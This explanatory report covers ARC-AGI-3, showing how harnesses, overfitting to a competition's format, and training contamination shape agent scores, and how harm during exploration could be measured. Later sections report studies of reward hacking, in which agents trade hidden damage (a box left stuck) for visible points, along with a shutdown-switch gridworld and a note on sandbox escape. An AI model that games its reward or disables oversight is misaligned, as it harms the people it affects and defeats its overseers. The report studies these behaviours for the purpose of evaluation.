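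At the launch in March, ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%. A harness could already make a large difference. On the first day, the company Symbolica reported 36.1% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness called Arcgentica. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.0% for the same run, rescored under the current formula.

Published comparisons often mix up these conditions. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports set its 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the first score came from the provider adapter and the second from the standard harness. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* had compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, although Sol's score was for the public games. The fair comparison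 between Astra and Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold gain in about two months.

### What a model remembers between moves

A language model retains nothing between requests, so its only information about the game so far is the text the harness sends it before each move. Current models write out private reasoning before answering, and this reasoning can be much longer than the answer.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model's input included its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

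A provider adapter gives the model access to its earlier reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the history gets too long, the adapter replaces old material with a summary, a process called *compaction*.

Suppose a model playing the gem game steps on the blue square (the vase), which disappears, and the level continues. The model might conclude that removing the blue square is not the goal, that it may be carrying the yellow square it stepped on earlier, and that it should try the green square next. It then submits its next move with the note "blue square vanished". If the harness retains the reasoning, the model still has all three conclusions on its next turn. Otherwise, it has only the note and must work them out again.

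This loss is probably worse for goals than for rules. An agent that forgets what a button does can press it again, but evidence against a wrong goal may have taken fifty actions to collect. None of the experiments in this section measured the two losses separately.

When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It finished all six levels of one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. OpenAI does not give a score for each setting alone.

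OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. Sol still scored below that average, but was much closer to it than to the official human score of 100%.

### Should every model get the same interface?

ARC Prize uses a standard harness to compare models under identical conditions. It says the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide which notes to keep. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with this harness. The shared interface also prevents developers from gaining an advantage through software that does part of the model's work.

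OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, both retain it. The standard harness discards that reasoning after each move, so it tests models under conditions that users of those products don't encounter. It also may not be neutral between models and people, since the human testers could remember their thoughts from earlier moves.

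François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he would allow general-purpose settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

Its results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games show how much the choice matters. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

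| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the standard harness at the highest, and the adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. Neither harness gives the model the rules or the goal, so Astra was evidently able to work out nearly all of these games. Most of what it lost under the standard harness must have come from how it handled its own history.

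A low standard score is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot infer goals. It may still reflect a real weakness in judging what is worth writing down, which an agent has to do on a long job. The standard harness measures this ability and goal inference together.

Constantin's headline goes too far in the other direction. In OpenAI's experiment, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier games even with retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored 99.9% on harder games with an adapter that provides the same two features. The adapter let Astra use its abilities, but Sol, an earlier model, was much less capable with similar help.

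The harness also affects how far apart models appear to be. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 points with provider adapters.

### Software that helps a model investigate

Developers have also built harnesses that do much more than preserve a model's reasoning. All the scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
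|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | 62.3% |
| NVIDIA's agent framework | 85.1% |
| Twin | 93.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Different teams produced these results, so small differences between them mean little. Codex lets the model keep files and run code. The last three systems also have the model write a program that simulates the game. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a single agent with 50 lines of instructions has to attach a prediction to every batch of actions, so each batch tests a prediction.

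Schema works much like Twin. The model writes the game as a program, and the harness checks the program against past observations and stops a plan at the first failed prediction. Schema leaves more decisions to the model than Twin does, because the model picks the planner's target. The target can be a win, an intermediate step or a situation that would settle an open question.

Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 played the ten public games that take people the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

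| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past observations | 62.3% |
| No planner | 59.2% |
| Rules written as prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The score fell most when the harness no longer stopped after a failed prediction. In one level of the game ls20, the model assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations that work only once. It continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, went back to a station it had already used and ran out of energy.

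Without a planner, the model had to work out its routes itself. On a later level of ls20, this version took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version, even though its program had passed all 252 checks against past observations. None of the variants isolates goal inference, so Schema's high score could come more from good planning than from better guesses about how to win.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on the 21 public games in DiG-bench, where the player can lose lives by making mistakes. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 games and lost 34 lives, while the basic harness won 11 and lost 96. The number of lives lost is a rough measure of how harmful an agent's exploration was, which an ARC-AGI-3 score does not record separately.

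### Keeping a complete record

Fox and colleagues came close to Schema's results with PRO-LONG, a much simpler harness that won first place in the ARC Prize 2026 paper track. It logs every observation, action and result, and the model searches the log with code. This avoids having to choose in advance which details to keep, which helps in a game with no stated goal because an event may look irrelevant until the model has a new idea about how to win.

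With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised the average score on the public games from 24.0% to 41.2%. The model needed good tools to benefit from it:

- With the log and a tool for reading files, it scored 23.1%.
- When it could also search for text patterns, it scored 27.2%.
- When it could also run Python, it scored 38.3%.
- With the full set of tools, including those for writing and editing files, it scored 41.2%.

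The log helped little in games where the current picture mostly reveals how the puzzle works. It helped much more in m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze. The model scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. It wrote its own simulator of the game, although the instructions did not emphasise this, and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves.

Better memory can raise a score without improving goal inference. Fox and colleagues also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a classic dungeon game that models' training data probably covers. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, and its best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, so the log evidently helps even when the model does not have to infer its goal.

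The choice of which runs to report can also make a system look much better. GPT-5.5 with PRO-LONG averaged 41.2% over five runs, but it scored 60.1% when Fox and colleagues kept only the best run of each game. Schema's original score of 98.98% also involved selection. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that they ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran any game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score.

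A rule like this hides some of the cases in which an agent settled on the wrong goal and never recovered. It is reasonable for testing whether a system can ever solve a game, but less suitable for predicting what an agent would do in an environment where it gets only one attempt.

### How GPT-6 Astra plays

Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 look more like algebra than prose. In the game s5i5, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of mechanisms that change length. In wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to track where the player was, what it was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize found similar notes in other models, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

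These notes are good evidence that Astra had learned the rules, but weaker evidence that it had inferred the goal. The examples that ARC Prize published cover positions, controls, lengths and planned moves. A plan implies some target, but Astra doesn't state in any of the examples what it thought would complete the level. Runs with the provider adapter scored higher, but they offer less evidence of what Astra took the goal to be and how it reached that score, because some of the reasoning the adapter preserves is hidden from the evaluator.

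ARC Prize also gave Astra the PRO-LONG harness and a sandbox for running code, and reports no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

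After the 2025 preview, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reported that action efficiency clearly separated human from AI performance. ARC Prize expected this gap to last even when AI systems could finish the games. However, with the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Play this efficient leaves few actions for testing other goals, for example by trying the exit without the gem. Astra may have made good guesses and stopped testing them once they worked. That strategy suits this benchmark, but it is probably the wrong one when a mistaken goal could do lasting harm.

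ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim Astra is AGI. It says the games are tightly bounded, with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Exact checks like Schema's depend on deterministic rules, and an agent inferring what a person wants may never get an answer as clear as a completed level.

### Playing offline

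The competition on the fully private games had stricter limits. Agents had nine hours, one graphics card and no internet access, so they could not use a company's largest models.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built for these conditions. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which Frieder compressed heavily to fit on the card. The agent tests its ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which it can consult after earlier parts of the conversation are gone.

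The agent does not train on the test games and has no learned strategy for exploring. It stores what it learns during play only in its files and the text of the conversation. One submission, however, switched after six hours to weights that Frieder had trained beforehand with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the agent's performance to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

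Its best submission scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won with a lower score, 72.56%, but public leaderboard scores are provisional and do not decide the final ranking. Both results are far above what the leading commercial models scored with the standard harness in March. The $700,000 Grand Prize requires a score of 100%, and Faisal reports that nobody has claimed it.

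## Overfitting to the format of a competition

A high score on games meant to be unfamiliar is good evidence about an agent only if the games were unfamiliar to it. The agent may have trained on the same games, its developers may have studied them, or it may have practised on so many similar games that it had little left to find out.

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines *evaluation overfitting* as doing well in an evaluation without doing well in the *target distribution*, the range of conditions that the evaluation represents. Its extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an agent learns to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. A designer who already knows the best policy can submit an agent that carries it out. That agent will beat any agent that has to learn, but it will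 be useless everywhere else.

Specialising an agent is overfitting when it improves the agent's test results at the expense of its performance in the conditions the test stands for. If people only want an agent to hover helicopters, specialising it for helicopters isn't overfitting. The ARC Prize Foundation wants its scores to measure how well a system performs on tasks that nobody prepared it for, so almost any preparation aimed at ARC-AGI-3 makes a score less informative.

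Most designers who overfit don't mean to. When they have a simulator, they can try one setting after another, and they learn something about the upcoming test from each trial.

### Four ways to prepare for the gem game

A developer who wanted a high score on the gem game could prepare an agent in at least four ways:

- *Memorising the task.* The agent stores "right, right, right, right" and plays it back.
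- *Tuning to the public tasks.* The developer plays the game, then writes a harness that picks up whatever it can and heads for the far side of the room.
- *Training on look-alikes.* The agent practises in a million generated rooms with gems, vases and exits.
- *Fitting the format.* The agent learns what all the games in the collection have in common. There are only a few buttons, the first level is easy, a level ends as soon as the player wins it, and a reset repairs whatever the player broke.

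Moving the gem to another cell is enough to expose an agent that has memorised a solution. Overfitting to the competition's format is much harder to detect, because it helps an agent in every game in the collection, including the secret ones.

Twin, the harness that tests tentative goals, permanently rules out a state as the goal if it reaches that state without winning. This relies on one of these conventions, that ARC-AGI-3 levels end the moment the player wins. If players had to press a "done" button after reaching the goal, Twin would reject the right goal the first time it got there.

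*ARC-AGI-3* uses "task-specific overfitting" for memorising and tuning, and "domain-specific overfitting" for training on look-alike games and for harnesses that contain strategies for the benchmark's games in general. It has no separate term for relying on the conventions that those games share.

### Scoring over a distribution of environments

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy is to test each agent on many environments drawn at random, and they call the source of these environments a *generalised environment*:

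```
G = (Θ, μ)      Θ is a set of environments
                μ gives the probability of drawing each one

score of agent x = average of S(x, θ) over environments θ drawn from G
```

For the gem game, Θ might contain every room of a certain size, with the gem, the vase and the exit in any cells. An agent that always presses "right" four times would win in very few of them.

In the *open* version of this method, designers know G and can draw as many practice rooms from it as they like, but they can't know which rooms will be in the test. They can still specialise in G, which is a problem if G poorly approximates what people care about. The *secret* version hides G and gives designers only a fixed set of practice rooms. This protects better against overfitting, but someone trustworthy has to run the test and keep G secret. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was feasible for a single competition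 but probably infeasible for comparing agents over many years.

They also propose a *meta-generalised* version, which draws a new G for each series of trials. One series of rooms might require the player to carry gems, and the next might require it to stack them. The agent's designer can't tell it in advance what the rooms in a series have in common, so the agent has to learn this itself, but that may take too many trials to be practical.

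Whiteson and colleagues tested the open version with three variants of a learning program. One was given the range of values its observations would take in each environment, one used a single range wide enough for every environment, and one adjusted its range as it ran. They tried 3,024 settings of each variant on 25 environments, then ran the best setting of each on 100 new ones. The adaptive variant roughly matched the one that was given the range and clearly beat the one with the wide range. In a test with only one environment, a designer could have looked up the right range, so adapting would have had no advantage.

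Averaging scores over environments can mislead when the scores are on different scales. Suppose agent X scores 1,000, 0 and 0 on three games and agent Y scores 100, 10 and 10. X has the higher average, but Y does better on two games. When Whiteson and colleagues combined three kinds of environment, the adaptive agent with the best average did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than another adaptive agent. ARC-AGI-3 partly avoids this problem by dividing people's action counts by the agent's and capping the result.

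### How the choice of games changes the winner

Even with many games, the ranking depends on which games the organisers choose. Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, collected nearly four million playthroughs of 108 General Video Game AI (GVGAI) games by 27 agents. For nearly every agent, they could select a set of games on which that agent came first. No organiser would choose games to favour one agent, but the competition used only ten games at a time, so an unintended bias in the choice could also have affected who won.

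They looked for the games that best tell agents apart, not the games that identify the best agent. They argue that looking for the latter makes little sense unless the whole collection represents all the games one cares about, which nobody could guarantee. Identifying one of 27 agents takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information, and the results of ten well-chosen games provided 4.68. Those ten games were therefore enough to recognise almost any agent, but not to show which agent was better in general.

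The GVGAI games also shared conventions that the best agents relied on. The survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues describes an experiment that tested the winners of the 2014 and 2015 contests without some of these conventions. In some runs the simulator was inaccurate, in others the game did not always carry out the agent's chosen move, and in others certain actions lost points. The organisers' simple sample agents rose to the top of the ranking, and the strong entries got worse. Agents that searched for an exact solution, such as YOLOBOT, performed very badly with the noise, while Monte Carlo tree search was quite robust.

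This comes close to testing format fitting directly, because the experimenters changed the conditions of play but kept the same kind of game. Format fitting does not fully explain the original results, though, since some agents did better than others under nearly all the conditions.

Anderson and colleagues' deceptive games broke the convention that points mark progress. According to the survey, the ranking on each of these games differed significantly from the ranking in the competition.

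### Learning one level of Zelda

Agents that learn by trial and error can overfit to a single level. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) trained the A2C algorithm on a GVGAI version of Zelda. The player has to take a key and leave through a door without being killed, and scores extra for killing enemies. The table shows average scores after 60 million training steps. The last training method used a new computer-generated level for every episode and made the levels harder as the agent improved.

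| Training | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Hard generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated levels | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| Highest possible score | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6.87 |

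The agent trained on level 0 of Zelda nearly mastered that level but did worse than random on three of the other four handmade levels. Judged by its training score alone, it would have seemed to understand the game.

Generated levels prevented this kind of memorising but allowed agents to overfit to the sort of level that the generator makes. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agent trained on progressively harder generated levels won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the five handmade ones. The Zelda results also suggest that generated levels can be a poor substitute for handmade ones. Training on four handmade levels gave a score of 1.91 on the fifth, compared with 0.96 after training on a practically endless supply of generated levels, although a single test level is weak evidence.

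CoinRun's levels were also computer-generated, but the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. An agent with the wrong goal could therefore do well on any number of new levels from that generator.

### Results that nobody could repeat

Researchers have to be able to reproduce an agent's advantage before they can test whether it carries over to other games. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing*, by Kowalski and Szykuła, reports that this was rarely possible in the early years of general game playing. Most programs were not publicly available, and researchers usually identified games only by name, even though one name could refer to several versions of the rules. In some matches, one agent ran on a laptop and its opponent on a cluster of computers.

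Their main example compares two systems for describing and simulating games, Ludii and Regular Boardgames. In the original results, Ludii simulated more games per second on nine of the eleven games they list. When Kowalski and Szykuła repeated the comparison with more closely matched rules and a newer version of Ludii, it was faster on only two. They had helped create Regular Boardgames, so they had a stake in the outcome, but they report that a later update from the Ludii project mostly agreed with their results.

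The example concerns the speed of software, not how well an agent plays, but it shows how easily a small difference in the rules can reverse a comparison, even when both games have the same name.

### What had the models already seen?

Large language models bring a further difficulty, because nobody outside the company that trained a model knows everything in its training data. The Foundation found a clue to Gemini 3 Deep Think's training data while testing the model on two earlier sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and 2. In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

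This shows that the model knew the format, and strongly suggests that it had trained on ARC data. It doesn't show that the model had seen the secret puzzles, because the public ones use the same colour code.

The Foundation suspects that developers went further, whether or not they meant to target ARC. A model can invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model may have practised almost everything a new one requires.

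Competitors certainly trained on look-alike puzzles in the public competition. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that the 2025 winning team needed several hundred thousand artificial practice puzzles to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2. They also found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whatever the method, and they attribute this drop to a shared weakness in combining rules. The drop is poor evidence of overfitting, though, because people also take about ten times as long to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

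The Foundation itself demonstrated memorisation on ARC-AGI-3 when it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. In October, *Memento 3* (2026) described an agent that also scored 100% on those games. This agent could not inspect the games' code and used 7,518 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. The two have the same score, although only the agent had to work out how to play.

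### A harness that worked on one game and not on another

The Foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, without access to the rest. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set. The Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

The Foundation concludes that such harnesses' performance on games their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. These two results are an odd illustration, because neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games the researchers worked on, and the harness apparently carried over to one but failed on the other. The results do show that a handcrafted harness can be very uneven, and that reporting only tr87 would be badly misleading.

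### Prime Agent on three sets of games

In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more general harness of the same name. It gives a model a Python session that persists between moves, a stored history, reusable notes and the ability to start copies of itself for subtasks. For ARC-AGI-3, they added only the connection to the games and a prompt adapted from the PRO-LONG harness. They report that Prime Agent raised the score from 30% to 95.5%.

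The size of that gain is uncertain. Karten and colleagues took the lower figure from official results because their own runs with the developers' harnesses scored below the published results. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. The 30% also appears to be Claude Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones.

On the 20 hardest games in *DiG-bench*, Prime Agent with Opus 5 did no better than Opus 5 alone. Prime Agent's strengths may be specific to ARC-AGI-3, but there are other possible explanations. DiG-bench's basic harness already lets a model keep its reasoning and nearly always its full history, so Opus 5 had less to gain from Prime Agent there. Most models also played each game only once. However, Schema, a harness that also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, clearly beat the basic harness on DiG-bench's public games.

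*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a third set of games, in which the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal and hidden rules determine which paths count. The study scores the first five levels of each game with ARC-AGI-3's efficiency measure. On 17 secret games, Prime Agent raised Opus 5's score from 30.6 to 68.1 and that of the open model Kimi K3 from 24.6 to 48.0.

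Ning and colleagues then counted only the levels whose winning moves Opus 5 had produced without code, and Prime Agent's score fell from 68.1 to 4.4. Most of the score therefore depended on programs that searched for or generated a path. Such programs are well suited to a grid where every path is clearly right or wrong, and probably less suited to DiG-bench's short strings with strange rules. If so, Prime Agent's skill extends beyond ARC-AGI-3 but works best in games of a certain form.

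Smaller differences in format also affect scores. In the study's own harness, where models could not run code, Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 when both received the board as text with a legend. When they received the raw 64-by-64 grid instead, both scores fell by more than half, and Opus 4.8 scored higher.

### New combinations and new rules

Witness also has a training set, so researchers can measure how far the benefits of practice extend. Its 22 training games use one group of basic rules. Of eight further games, four combine those rules in new ways, and the other four use basic rules that never appear in training.

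Suppose an agent in the gem game has trained in some rooms where it must carry a gem and in others where it must not cross its own path. If it has only learned a list of rules to try, it could do well in a room that combines these two rules, but it would have no advantage in a room with a new rule, such as not breaking the vase.

Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, by rewarding it mainly for each level it solved. It improved on both the new combinations and the new rules. Its scores on the new rules started near zero, but by the end of training they were similar to its scores on the new combinations, so the model had evidently learned more than how to recombine familiar rules. These eight games are an imperfect test, because the researchers used them to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

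On the 17 secret games, whose rules also never appear in training, the model's score rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It completed 122 of a possible 1,700 levels, up from 67, which is a large relative gain but still left most levels unfinished. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not improve.

Training may not have made Qwen3.8-27B better at discovering rules. In a separate test, models received a written statement of each game's rules and win condition. Opus 5 scored 97.8 with this statement and 63.6 with general advice of the same length. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B scored 10.1 and 9.1 respectively, so it could hardly use the rules even when it had them. Training could have raised its scores by making it better at carrying out plans, or at using features common to all Witness games, such as the highlighting of cells where a path breaks a rule.

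Four outside tests had none of these features. The model had to decipher invented codes, discover physical laws, rule out hypotheses quickly, and choose experiments that could disprove its own ideas. The trained model improved by 4.1 points on average. The gains were clear for deciphering codes (4.8) and ruling out hypotheses (2.3), but uncertain for the other two tests. The gains are small, but fitting the format of Witness can't easily explain them.

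Witness tells the player to reach the goal cell, so all of these results concern hidden rules more than hidden goals.

### How well the defences work

Secret games prevent an agent from memorising solutions, provided the secret games differ enough from the public ones. In the 2018 GVGAI learning contest, one secret level closely resembled a training level. On that level, DQN, a standard learning algorithm, scored 61.5, while the planning agent OLETS scored 41.7 even though it had a simulator. On the next secret level of the same game, DQN scored −1 and OLETS scored 48.6.

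Secrecy also makes results harder to study. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* entry in a Stanford measurement database, ARC Prize publishes per-game results only for the public set. It gives only totals for the private sets, so outside researchers can't check whether a model failed there because it misunderstood the goal.

Drawing the secret games from a different distribution also protects against tuning to the public ones. The Foundation designed its private games to share few mechanics with the public games. The private games are also considerably harder, so a lower score on them may come from overfitting or from difficulty. A very high score is easier to interpret. Tuning to the public games is a poor explanation for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private ones. It could still have been trained on look-alikes, because the private games use the same grid and controls as the public ones.

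The Foundation's novelty test, which looks for a shared program at least 50% shorter than two separate ones, can pass two games whose solutions are nearly identical. If each game has a 200-line solution and 180 of those lines are the same, a program for both games needs the 180 shared lines plus 20 for each game, or 220 in total. That is 45% shorter than 400, so the games count as different. If every program is as short as possible, the saving can reach 50% only when a single program solves both games without any additions. Real programs contain some unnecessary code, so the test may catch a few more cases.

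A generator can produce new games faster than people can. Witness's generator checks each new rule against an archive of old ones. It also lists wrong rules that a player might believe and includes levels that refute them, which helps test inference because a player with the wrong idea should eventually fail. The generator's filters rejected 97% of candidate levels, mostly because random play could solve them or too many paths worked. But Frogs showed that agents can also learn the patterns in a generator's games.

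Organisers can also replace the games for every contest, as GVGAI did. The organisers of a text-adventure contest similarly replaced their single test game with 20 games from the web. *The Text-Based Adventure AI Competition* (2018) explains that entrants had tended to overfit to the single game. However, new games make scores harder to compare between years, and every GVGAI game was still written in the same description language.

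All these defences change the games but not the format, so none of them would detect an agent that assumes a level ends when it is won, or that a reset undoes everything.

### A general skill or a familiar format

Developers who train on thousands of games can reply that anyone gets good at unfamiliar games this way. A person who has played many puzzle games will probably do better at the next one, and few people would call that cheating. There is also some evidence that training on games improves language models at other tasks. Ning and colleagues cite work in which training on Sokoban and Tetris improved performance on planning tasks, and other work in which playing competitive games raised scores on reasoning tests by up to 10 points.

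An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by changing a convention and keeping the rest of the game the same. Researchers would train one of two copies of a model on look-alikes, then have both copies play new games in the usual format and in an altered one. In the altered gem game, for example, bringing the gem to the exit would not end the level until the player pressed "done".

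If training raises scores by 30 points in the usual format and by about as much in the altered one, the model has learned something general, but if the gain disappears in the altered format, it has mostly learned the format. The trained model might even score lower there than the untrained one, because it would treat the level continuing as proof that its goal was wrong.

The altered games might be harder, so first-time human players should try both versions to measure the difference in difficulty. The experimenter should also change one convention at a time, since an agent may cope with a "done" button and still assume that a reset will repair the vase. In some runs, the instructions could mention the change. If an agent recovers fully after reading that levels no longer end by themselves, it had the skill and lacked one fact, which is a much smaller problem than being unable to play without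 the convention.

The "done" button would also record what the agent thinks the goal is. An agent that walks to the exit without the gem and presses the button has shown that it thought it could win without the gem.

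## Measuring the harm an agent does while it explores

The gem game has no penalty for breaking the vase, and a benchmark that scores like ARC-AGI-3 would reward a player for doing so. Suppose people typically take the four-move route along the bottom row, which makes the human baseline four moves. An agent that walks around the vase needs six moves and scores (4/6)² = 44%, while an agent that breaks it scores 100%. If people had typically walked around the vase, the baseline would be six moves. The agent that walked around it would then score 100%, and the agent that broke it would get the maximum of 115%.

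Danger to the player affects the score only through the moves it wastes. Suppose the room also has a deadly square and the baseline is still four. An agent that steps on the square after two moves, resets, and then wins in four more uses seven actions, including the reset, and scores 33%. An agent that stays well away from the square and wins in eight moves scores 25%, so dying once is the better strategy.

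### What to count as harm

An evaluator can measure harm separately by counting constraint violations, irreversible changes, or side effects. *Constraint violations* are events that somebody has listed in advance as unacceptable, such as deaths or collisions. Counting irreversible changes requires no such list. Counting side effects requires the evaluator to know the goal, because a side effect is a change that the goal did not require. The same event can be included in one count but not another.

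| Event | Constraint violation? | Irreversible? | Side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player picks up the gem | No | Yes, because it cannot put the gem down | No |
| The player breaks the vase | Only if somebody listed it | Yes | Yes |
| The player leaves a chair in a doorway | Only if somebody listed it | No | Yes |

A strict rule against irreversible changes would make the gem game unwinnable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* with the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

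An agent that hasn't worked out the goal can't tell a side effect from progress, but the evaluator knows the goal and can keep a record of side effects without ever showing it to the agent.

### A visible reward and a hidden score

Leike and colleagues built their gridworlds around such a record, the hidden score R\* that the evaluator keeps alongside the visible reward R. In the grid where a box blocks the way, the two routes are worth the following, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026):

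| Route | R | R\* |
|---|---|---|
| Short, leaving the box stuck in a corner | 45 | 35 |
| Longer, leaving the box where the agent can move it back | 43 | 43 |

The agent gains two visible points by doing ten points of hidden damage.

Another grid tests safe exploration. A robot on an island has to reach a goal and breaks if it enters the water. R and R\* are identical here, so the agent isn't missing any information about what the designers want. It also receives its distance from the nearest water at every step. The designers want it to stay out of the water even while it is learning.

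Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. Both learned to push the box regardless of whether they could move it back. Both also learned to reach the goal on the island, but they ignored the distance reading because neither had a mechanism for treating it as a limit. They stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, which their final scores on the island would not have shown.

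Those agents date from 2017 and started out knowing nothing about water or boxes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives more recent evidence from text versions of the same grids. Its prompt contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but no objective, so the models had to guess it. All four models nearly solved the island without training on it, probably because they recognised the danger from the symbols, as they did with lava in another grid.

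They did worse with the box:

| Model | Average R | Average R\* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

According to the study, these differences are not large. But the biggest penalty in the original grid is 10 points, so if the text version kept that maximum, every model left the box stuck in at least 64% of its episodes. A language model's training data includes the fact that water damages robots, but nothing in the grid suggests that anyone wants to retrieve the box.

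An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a third grid, a tile sometimes shuts the agent down, and the designers want the agent to accept that risk instead of disabling the switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as well as possible because it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

The study also used rewards to train smaller models on the island, and most of them learned to head for the water. Entering the water ends the episode, just as reaching the goal does, and ending early spares the agent the points it would lose with each further step. The models apparently mistook the water for the goal, so their unsafe exploration and their wrong goal were the same error.

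*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives agents the layout and mechanics of five gridworlds but doesn't tell them what makes an action dangerous. They have to work that out from experience, using warnings that carry a single bit of information. An agent that learns this way will usually have to do some damage before it knows what to avoid.

### A limit on accidents during learning

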